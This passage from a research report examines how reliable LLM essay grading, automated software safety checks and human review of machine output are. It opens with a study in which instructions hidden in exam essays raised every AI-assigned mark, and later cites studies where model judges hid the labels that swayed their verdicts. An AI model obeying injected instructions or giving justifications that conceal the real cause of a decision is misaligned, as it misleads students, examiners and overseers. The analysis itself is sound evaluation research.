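A newer problem is that students can hide instructions to the language model in their essays, because the model receives the marking instructions and the essay as one stream of text. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added such an instruction to real examination essays. Every mark rose, by between 2 and 16 points on a 27-point scale. The average rise was 6.43 points, nearly a quarter of the scale, which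 would be worth a student's effort. The marking prompt had no protection against the attack, so a defended system might do better.

### Second-language writers, dialect and identity

If two groups of students get different average marks, their writing may differ in quality, or the marker may be treating equally good writing differently. One way to separate these is to keep an essay's content and change its style. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 essay answers and made three altered versions of each. They then told two models to mark the content from 1 to 10 and ignore grammar, style and informal language. Both models took marks off anyway:

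| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

The effect sizes (Cohen's d, here the average penalty divided by how much it varied between essays) ranged from 0.64 to 4.25. The 4.25, for informal language on Llama, mainly reflects how uniform the penalty was. The same changes made little difference to answers in mathematics and programming. The sample was small (twenty essays), and no human marked the altered versions. Slang can weaken an argument for human readers too, and Walsh and Ivan cite research in which trained markers gave very different marks to texts with and without spelling errors.

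Real essays are more representative but harder to interpret. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a fine-tuned model to mark 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages. Human raters had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model gave speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points more on a five-point scale than speakers of East Asian languages. German speakers averaged 0.55 standard deviations above the mean for their band, and Japanese and Korean speakers 0.34 below. Of the essays that human raters had placed in the high band, the model also rated high 86 percent of those by German speakers and 52 percent of those by Japanese speakers.

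This does not prove that the model is biased. The high band covers human marks from 4 to 5, and 61 percent of the German speakers' essays were in it, compared with 17 percent of the Japanese speakers'. The German speakers' essays were probably nearer the top of the band. Errors in the human ratings also add to the gap, because a medium rating is more likely to be an underestimate for a writer from a stronger group. Even a perfect marker would therefore show some gap. Gayed ruled out the mix of languages in the training essays as an explanation, but could not separate real differences in quality from bias because the public data contain only the bands. That would take finer marks, preferably from several people per essay.

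Another approach is to compare the score gap between groups under human marking with the gap under machine marking. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for school science answers. The machine did not distort the gap between English learners and other students when its training data included about 1,000 or 30,000 answers from English learners, but there were signs that it might with about 200. This method treats the human gap as correct, so it cannot detect a bias that the machine has copied from human markers.

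In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) asked whether GPT-4o could infer students' backgrounds from their essays, and whether its marking errors were related to this. GPT-4o identified native and non-native English speakers with 75 to 87 percent accuracy. In five of the six essay sets, over 90 percent of the writers were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been right more often. In the sixth set, where a quarter were non-native, GPT-4o did better than that. Among writers whose background it identified correctly, the average marking error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers on a six-point scale. But the writers it recognised as non-native probably made more visible language errors, which may be why their essays were harder to mark. Gender made little difference.

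Some systems show no such problem. Wilkens and colleagues found no gender or language bias in their main analysis of French certification essays or in the essays marked by a large panel. They found small language effects only among essays on which the human raters disagreed.

Most of the evidence on dialect comes from outside essay marking. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score answers during chatbot training. These models matched human preferences about 4 percent less accurately on texts in African American Language than on texts in White Mainstream English, and often preferred the texts in White Mainstream English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) compared ratings of tweets with the same meaning in two dialects and found more bias when a model was given both versions together. Comparative judgement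 may carry the same risk, because it always shows two pieces of writing together.

Details about the student in the prompt may also affect a model's marking. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different marks when the description of the student's race, social class and school changed. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) reports that models gave the same essays more praise and less constructive criticism if the prompt described the student as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female or learning-disabled. Schools can avoid this by leaving such details out of the prompt, but they cannot remove clues about the student from the writing itself.

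### How the prompt changes the mark

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared two kinds of prompt. A short prompt gave the scale and, where there were several criteria, their names. A long prompt included the full rubric. The best of their five models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached these kappas with the human marks:

| Marks required for each essay | Short prompt | Full rubric |
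|---|---|---|
| One overall mark | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Three separate marks | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Six separate marks | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The full rubric made all five models better at giving a single mark but worse at giving three, and it had mixed effects when they gave six. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with one another, but they did not test this. An exam board that pastes in its whole mark scheme may therefore get worse marking.

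The six-mark essays came from students learning English, and the model marked their grammar particularly harshly. With the short prompt, its grammar marks averaged 1.04 points below the human marks on a scale from 1 to 5, while its cohesion marks averaged only 0.12 below. Human raters often adjust for writers who are still learning English, but the prompt left out this context, which may explain part of the harshness.

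Rewording a rubric can change how harshly models mark relative to one another. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English rubric, about one pair of models in five swapped places in the order from harshest to most generous, though the order stayed nearly the same when he paraphrased the Portuguese one. A school that picks a model for its severity cannot assume that the model will be as severe, compared with the others, after the rubric is reworded.

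### Whether the rubric controls the mark

If a machine gives separate marks for grammar and vocabulary, readers will assume that it judged them separately. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) tested this assumption inside 25 base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. It used 75 responses from a Taiwanese university English test.

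A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. Huang and colleagues first showed that a simple statistical model could predict the human mark from these activations. Predictions from the best layer accounted for 77 percent of the variation in marks on the longest task and 43 percent on the shortest.

Another model then damaged each of 26 good responses on one criterion at a time, such as grammar. Two trained raters correctly identified the damaged criterion in all 104 versions. Subtracting the average activations for the damaged versions from those for the originals gave a "direction" for each criterion. On the two longer tasks, the directions for different criteria were partly distinct.

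In the decisive test, the researchers added a direction to a model's activations while it marked a damaged essay. If the model judged criteria separately, adding the grammar direction should help an essay with damaged grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction would. The directions for five of the six criteria raised the mark by 0.17 to 0.36 points, but the matching direction raised it by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one on average, or about 2 percent of the effect. This advantage grew to 8 percent for the directions the researchers had measured most reliably. The models therefore contained information about the separate criteria, but they marked essays as if they had one general control for quality.

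The models were small, with at most about 10 billion parameters, and most agreed poorly with human markers, though the seven that agreed best showed the same pattern. Models trained to follow instructions or to mark essays might behave differently, but nobody has yet tested them this way. Human markers also show the halo effect, and the data included no human marks for individual criteria, so the models may have been reproducing a human habit.

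### Whether the explanation gives the real reason

Language models can write a justification for every mark. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found that the justifications from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were close in meaning to those of human raters, but this similarity doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the marks.

A better test is to add an irrelevant detail that changes the verdict, then check whether the explanation mentions it. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models compared pairs of texts carrying false labels. They favoured texts labelled as new over those labelled as old, and texts labelled as human over those labelled as machine-written, but never mentioned the labels in their justifications. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) ran a similar test on more models and found that they rarely acknowledged the labels.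 Neither study involved marking student essays, but both show that a plausible explanation can leave out something that affected the decision.

A model's explanation can also be right when its mark is wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two mathematics answers for which a model identified the student's key error but still gave too many marks.

Reasoning has a better chance of affecting the mark if the model writes it before giving the mark. *EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project with the English exam board AQA, stopped a model after each step of its reasoning and calculated its expected mark at that point, to find which steps moved it away from the examiner's mark. In one example, the model correctly credited two points, then rejected two correct phrases because their wording differed from the mark scheme. The researchers rewrote such steps, trained the model on the corrected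 reasoning, and then trained it further to avoid steps that moved it far from the examiner's mark. Its average kappa on unseen short-answer questions rose from 0.73 to 0.79. The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which a school using a commercial chatbot may not have.

Human explanations are also an imperfect guide. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports that one assessor wrote "Decent number of citations" three times and gave marks of 6, 7 and 8. But an explanation can show what markers disagree about. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai bar examination answer marks of 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave 1 treated the failure to cite a section of the law as decisive, while the others gave credit for the analysis. A senior examiner could decide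 how to treat that omission for every candidate.

### What a reviewer could see in one essay

A reviewer who reads the essay should notice nonsense, repetition or an answer to the wrong question. They should also notice hidden instructions, provided they see exactly the text the machine received, including anything invisible on the printed page. They can also spot an explanation that contradicts its mark. These faults are easy to see, and a reviewer can correct them one at a time.

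Group bias, by contrast, shows up only when someone compares many essays. A reviewer who sees a 3.5 that should have been a 3.8 will usually find it reasonable, because two careful people often differ by more than that. Suppose human and machine marks typically differ by 0.7 points, and the machine is 0.3 points harsher on one group than on another. An 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would require about 85 double-marked essays from each group. Larger faults can be detected with far fewer essays. Kucia and colleagues could detect the harsh grammar marks with five essays, but needed between 515 and 1,460 to detect the much smaller average error in the overall mark when the prompt included the full rubric.

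Comparing a machine's marks with examiners' marks cannot reveal a fault they share, however many essays are compared. If both mark down informal writing when the rubric says to ignore it, their marks will agree. Having both mark formal and informal versions of the same essay would expose the fault in each.

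## What automated checks can establish about software safety

Automated checks can give much firmer evidence about software than a comparison with human markers can give about an essay, because anyone can run a program and confirm that it crashes. But each check covers only a particular property, such as freedom from crashes, and a program with that property can still hurt someone. The published evidence comes mostly from civilian open-source code and mostly concerns security flaws. Weapons and vehicles often run programs written for special hardware, so the published error rates may not apply to them.

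### Testing and fuzzing

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass proves only that the program behaved correctly on that input, in that environment, and there are usually far too many inputs to try them all. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and running them all at a billion a second would take 584 years.

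Test suites also miss faults in practice. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes bugs that open-source developers accepted into their code and later fixed. A formal specification distinguishes the faulty version from the corrected one, but the project's own tests do not.

Fuzzing automates the choice of inputs. A fuzzer generates millions of inputs and records any that crash the program. It usually makes new inputs by altering earlier ones, and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. False alarms are rare because an engineer can run the same input again and watch the program fail. However, a fuzzer normally detects only crashes and similar errors, so it will miss a program that runs smoothly but gives the wrong answer.

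Fuzzing also misses many crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed important open-source projects continuously for years. Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points (places where outside data enters a program) in roughly a thousand of those projects. Claude Opus 4.6 caused a basic crash in 150 to 175 cases and a somewhat worse one in about 100. A later model, Mythos Preview, caused 595 crashes of those two kinds and took complete control of the program in ten cases. Software with a clean fuzzing record can therefore still contain serious faults that a better attacker could find.

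### Static analysis

A static analyser examines code without running it, usually by searching for patterns that often indicate a bug, such as using memory after releasing it. A pass means only that no pattern matched. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) tested six analysers on 192 known vulnerabilities in open-source C programs, and the analysers missed between 47 and 80 percent of them. Combining analysers reduced the misses to between 30 and 69 percent, but raised the share of functions flagged by 15 percentage points. The sample may make the tools look worse than they are, since developers had probably already fixed the flaws that analysers find easily.

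A sound analyser can guarantee that a program is free of certain errors. It calculates an overestimate of everything the program could do, so if the overestimate contains no division by zero, for example, the program can never divide by zero. The overestimate also includes behaviour that can never occur, which causes false alarms, but careful tuning can remove them. In 2003 a French analyser called Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, a civilian airliner, had no run-time errors of this type in its 132,000 lines of C. Software without run-time errors can still be unsafe, for example if it moves a control surface the wrong way.

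### How formal verification works

Formal verification can cover the program's intended behaviour as well. Consider a program that controls the latch holding a drone's cargo. An engineer first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Here it might be that the latch opens exactly when the operator presses the release button:

open ⇔ pressed

The program is a single instruction, open := pressed.

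The proof has only two cases. If the operator has pressed the button, the program sets "open" to true, and if not, it sets "open" to false. The specification requires both results, so the program meets it on every possible input. Real programs need much longer proofs. For each loop, for instance, someone has to find a statement that stays true however many times the loop repeats.

A proof checker then confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. It is a small program, so experts can examine it thoroughly. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof-writing an ideal task for language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker will reject it and the model can try again, so nobody has to read the proof.

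Finally, every proof rests on assumptions about the hardware and the environment. The latch proof is based on a mathematical description of the processor, and does not apply if the real processor behaves differently. In the proof, "pressed" refers to the signal that reaches the program, which may be wrong if a wire is loose.

Now suppose the drone is on the ground with a technician working underneath. Someone presses the button and the cargo falls on the technician. The program has met its specification, and the proof is still valid. The specification omitted the hazard. An engineer who thinks of it can add a second requirement:

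open ⇒ airborne

The original program now fails, because it opens the latch when the operator has pressed the button and the drone is not airborne. Changing the instruction to `open := pressed and airborne` fixes this, but the operator then cannot drop the cargo in an emergency if the sensor wrongly reports that the drone is on the ground. A proof checker cannot be used to determine which danger is worse.

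### seL4 and the 123 libraries

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs separate. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that, for every input, the code does exactly what its specification says. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but the seL4 result is well established. The original 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written machine instructions were correct.

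One of the few public tests of seL4 on a military vehicle was part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Professional hackers started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer and could not break out of it into the flight controls. The kernel's guarantee covers that separation but not mistakes in the flight-control program itself, which seL4 would run as written.

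Few organisations could afford such proofs, at 20 person-years for 8,700 lines. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the work, which took a few weeks. Researchers turned existing fuzz tests, which try only a sample of inputs, into statements about every input. For 239 entry points, Claude proved that the compiled test program ends normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The core of the proof checker Rocq then accepted the proofs.

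The guarantee applies only to a program with a single thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory, a RISC-V processor and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. Most computers that use these libraries have a different type of processor. The proofs cover only functions that the 239 entry points reach. In some cases Claude patched bugs first, so the proof covers the patched code and not the version people were already using. Claude also failed to prove some targets, so the figure of 123 is not a success rate.

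The property is also much weaker than seL4's. An image library that turned every X-ray into its mirror image would satisfy the property, as long as the library didn't crash or fail an assertion in the test. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) suggests that engineers name the property they have proved instead of calling a program "formally verified". That would help an official approving software, who would otherwise have to guess whether "verified" meant something like seL4 or only the absence of crashes.

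The faults that remain in a proved program tend to be in code the proof doesn't cover, as a test of another program shows. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in a system called Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that left the data uncompressed. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had Claude attack lean-zip with more than 105 million fuzzing runs. These found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they showed that a tiny malicious file could crash the part that reads archives, which nobody had verified. They also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs and every such proof assumes is correct.

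### When a model also writes the specification

When proofs take little effort to produce, the work shifts to the specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had proved key security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but a reviewer has to check only the roughly 26,000 lines that the proofs assume are correct, which contain the specifications and a description of the processor. Researchers guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

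A high verification rate can mean little, because a verifier can accept a program that states no requirement for its result. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a standard set of coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. Of these, 94.7 percent stated no requirement for the result, and only 1.9 percent linked the result to a definition in a separate specification. The instructions hadn't asked the model for such requirements, so these figures don't measure its ability.

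Even when a specification exists, it can be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires the answer to be zero or more, a program that always returns 0 has a valid proof, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. In their own system, every accepted proof refers to a specification, yet 11 percent of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15 percent on another. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a verifier accepted an empty specification because any program satisfies it.

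A model that sees the program while writing the specification may copy the program's mistakes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of them faulty. They gave models each program with its written requirements, without saying whether the program was correct. A faulty program should fail when checked against a good specification, but some of the models' specifications were so weak, or followed the faulty code so closely, that the program passed. Having a model reason in ordinary language was also a better guide to whether a program met its requirements than the formal specifications were.

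Tolmach and Klaus describe a similar problem with the formal descriptions that models write of existing systems. In one benchmark, nearly all the descriptions were grammatically valid, but they scored only about 46 percent for matching the real code. One description of a widely used database essentially reproduced the textbook algorithm from a published paper.

People make mistakes in specifications too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit a benchmark for verified programming and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. The benchmark's creators had accepted all of them. A reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a specification is correct, unless the reviewer has tested it on examples, including some that it should reject.

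### Language models that review code

A language model can also read code and report problems, as a human reviewer would. A pass from the model does not prove that the code is free of defects. Its value as evidence depends on how often the model misses defects, which someone has to measure.

DARPA has run the two largest public competitions between automated security systems. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, machines successfully attacked only 20 of 87 vulnerable programs, according to *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017). Systems in the later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The scored tasks came from 24 civilian open-source projects and contained 63 vulnerabilities, most of them written by the organisers. DARPA announced that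 the systems had together found 54 and patched 43. All seven systems therefore missed the same nine, or 14 percent, and a customer who bought only one system should expect it to miss more.

The systems had to back each reported vulnerability with an input that made the program fail, which kept false alarms fairly low. For most teams, over 80 percent of these reports and over 75 percent of the patches were valid. The exceptions were Theori, with 62 percent of reports and 32 percent of patches, and Fuzzing Brain, with 80 percent of reports and 23 percent of patches. Patches are harder to judge because they must remove the flaw without breaking anything else.

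Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability rather than skill. Three systems largely stopped working during the final, two of them probably because one large project filled their disks. Even the winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, silently failed on every task from a Java project with seven vulnerabilities. Someone reading only the list of findings could have mistaken the failure for a clean result. An official who relies on a tool's clean report therefore needs evidence that the tool ran.

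Doing well in the competition also didn't make a system easy for others to use. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that all seven systems were largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. They adapted one of the systems, Atlantis, to run elsewhere and used it to find 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them severe, in eight projects.

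False alarms are far more common when a model doesn't have to demonstrate the flaw. In 2025 Semgrep, a security company that sells a competing kind of tool, ran two AI coding agents on 11 open-source web applications and judged only 14 percent of one agent's reports and 18 percent of the other's to be real vulnerabilities. Also in 2025, the researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 a section of the Linux kernel containing a flaw he had already found. The model identified it in only 8 of 100 attempts and reported a non-existent bug in 28. Newer models are much stronger, as the Mythos results suggest, so these rates are out of date. Heelan's experiment still shows that a single pass is weak evidence, because the same model may find a flaw on the next attempt that it missed on the first.

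Requiring a demonstration makes some safety faults harder to report. A software crash is easy to demonstrate, but the drone's latch can open over a technician without the software crashing. To report that fault, a model would have to know that people work under the drone.

### What a flag or a pass means

How far an official should trust a checker's verdict depends on how common defects are, as well as on the checker's error rates. Suppose 20 of 1,000 software releases have a critical defect, and a checker catches 90 percent of the defective releases but wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones.

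| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged releases (27 percent) are defective. The other 49 are false alarms. There are this many because the 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to 980 sound releases. Semgrep's figures are also shares of flagged reports, so they are comparable with the 27 percent, not the 5 percent.

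A release that passes the check has about a 0.2 percent chance of containing a defect, down from 2 percent before the check. If people examine only the flagged releases, they look at 67 instead of 1,000, but two defective releases go into use. That may be acceptable for a payroll program but not for a flight-control program.

If 10 percent of releases were defective, the same checker would flag 135, two-thirds of them defective, and pass 865, 10 of them defective. A release that passed would then be more than five times as likely to have a critical defect as before. AI-written code could cause such a rise in defective releases. The US National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) cites a study of GitHub's Copilot in which about 40 percent of the generated code was vulnerable. That study used an early model, so military offices would need a current figure for their own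 software.

The missed defects are hard to count. If examiners perfectly inspected a random 100 of the 933 passed releases, there would be about an 80 percent chance that they found neither of the two defective ones, and they could easily conclude that the checker missed nothing. A quicker way to estimate its miss rate is to plant known defects and count how many it finds, as DARPA did, but planted defects may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

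### Drafting hazard analyses

All these checks need someone to define what counts as a failure. For safety, that definition comes from a hazard analysis, which a language model can draft. Given a description of a system, the model lists ways the system might cause harm, with possible causes and safeguards. The draft proves nothing by itself, but it may remind an engineer of a hazard such as the one to the technician under the drone.

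The best-known experiments are small and used early versions of ChatGPT. Diemert and Weber (2023) had ChatGPT suggest causes of hazards for three versions of a simple system, and concluded that it could be useful to a human analyst. Qi and colleagues (2023) tried it on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They found it too unreliable without human intervention, although with a carefully designed procedure it sometimes did better than human experts. Both studies used civilian examples. Newer models would probably do better.

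Neither kind of error is easy to measure. Experts can cross out the irrelevant hazards in a draft, which gives a rough false-alarm rate, but nobody has a complete list against which to count the missing ones. A method ecologists use to estimate fish populations could help. Suppose an analyst lists 30 hazards, a model lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The analyst found 18 of the model's 24, or three-quarters. If the analyst found the same share of all hazards, there are about 40 in total. The two lists contain 36 different hazards, so about four are missing from both.

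This estimate assumes that the analyst and the model overlook different hazards. If both tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

### Shared blind spots

The idea that a second checker will catch what the first one missed depends on the same assumption. In the example of 1,000 releases, the first checker misses two of the 20 defective releases. A second checker with the same 90 percent detection rate would have about a one in ten chance of missing each of those two if its errors were independent of the first checker's, but it would miss both if it failed to detect the same kinds of defect.

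In a classic 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without consulting each other. The program decided whether to launch an interceptor in an imaginary anti-missile system. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others gave the right answer more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Given the failure rates of the individual versions, independent errors would have coincided on only about 126 inputs.

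The students hadn't copied one another. Some parts of the problem were simply harder, and different people made mistakes there, sometimes the same mistake. Eckhardt and Lee had described the effect mathematically the year before. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a particular input. The chance that two versions both fail on an input picked at random is then

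E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variation in difficulty between inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Real problems always have some harder parts, so two versions will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when the programmers work separately.

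Language models have more in common than those students had, because they learn from much of the same text and code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The study used general questions, not code reviews, but its results suggest that buying the model that writes the code and the model that checks it from different suppliers gives less protection than it seems to.

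*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex write specifications for 527 programming problems and then judge whether each specification was correct. The model wrongly rejected 26 of the 336 specifications that passed the benchmark's tests (8 percent) and accepted 49 of the 191 that failed (26 percent). The experiment didn't include a judge from another model family, so it cannot show how many of those 49 were accepted because the model had the same blind spot when writing and judging, and how many were just difficult to judge.

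A different kind of check is more likely to help than a second model of the same kind. Fuzzing found the fault in lean-zip's unverified archive reader because it runs the program and doesn't rely on anyone's reasoning about it. Where two models must be used, the checker can work from the requirements before it sees the code. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this, having the model first work out the expected result from the written requirements alone, but some faulty programs still passed. Requirements in ordinary language are also often imprecise, as the National Academies note, and two models that misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way will agree that the program is correct.

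## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

A human reviewer can notice things that no automated check covers, such as a technician standing under a drone. But reviewers usually see the machine's answer before forming their own, and it influences them. In experiments, people given machine advice accepted many wrong answers and changed some right ones. How much a review helps depends largely on whether the reviewer is better at the task than the machine and how often the machine is wrong.

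### Missed events and wrong instructions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong. It can cause an omission error, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning, or a commission error, in which someone follows a wrong instruction.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA, tested how well people catch an automated aid's errors. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons in response to 100 events. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

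Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. Yet on average they guessed that the aid was right only about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure for both announcements and instructions was 94 percent.

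Even so, students with the aid did better overall because it helped on the many occasions when it was right. They responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. A reviewer reading one essay has fewer distractions than a student operating a joystick, so the error rates may not apply to essay review.

### Recognising aircraft with machine advice

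People can also reject good advice from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both tendencies among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

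Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI. But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, and many participants had good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, with the whole aircraft in view and no time limit, they averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

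Army cadets were misled by the AI less often than members of the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right; for trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8 and 18 percent.

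The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, but the analysis adjusts for that. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested. This description had almost no effect on the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the results, but they did not test this, and the cadets took the survey three years after the public did.

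The researchers report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include trials in which people gave the right answer, received the same answer from the AI, and kept it.

### Teachers who see a mark first

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment on 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of its five parts were correct. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved 8, and others saw work with one, which deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system, then asked them all for their own mark.

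A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been three points away from the fair one. On average, teachers ended up 1.6 points away if they thought the mark came from AI, and 1.4 if they thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22 percent. The supposed source made no significant difference when the mark was too generous.

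On average, the teachers had a lower opinion of the AI marker than of the human one, yet they corrected its harsh marks less. This is a problem for essay marking because most of the language models in Sunkavalli's audit marked more harshly than humans, so reviewers may be worst at correcting the most common kind of error. The exercises were also easier to check than an essay, since anyone could work out the fair mark from the list. A reviewer with only a rubric has less reason to be sure that a displayed mark is wrong.

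Every teacher in the Greek experiment saw a mark, so the results do not show how much more accurate the teachers would have been without one. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, an experiment registered in 2025, includes that comparison by randomly assigning teachers to see no AI mark, a suggested mark, or a suggested mark with an explanation.

### Engineers who review code

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) draws on over 50 hours of recordings of 29 professional developers reviewing programs with or without an automatically generated review. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the automated reviews changed where developers looked. Developers who had them found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, took just as long, and were no more confident in their conclusions. A current model would point out more of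 the serious problems, but developers who look mainly where it points would probably still miss the rest.

People often do not review AI-written code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) on GitHub. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing on the others. Military programs have stricter procedures, so the proportions will differ, but an auditor still cannot treat a record of a review as proof that a person checked the code.

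There is little research on how well engineers catch errors in AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias and fatigue in reviewers of such code as subjects for future studies.

### People and machines combined

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured each difference in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23.

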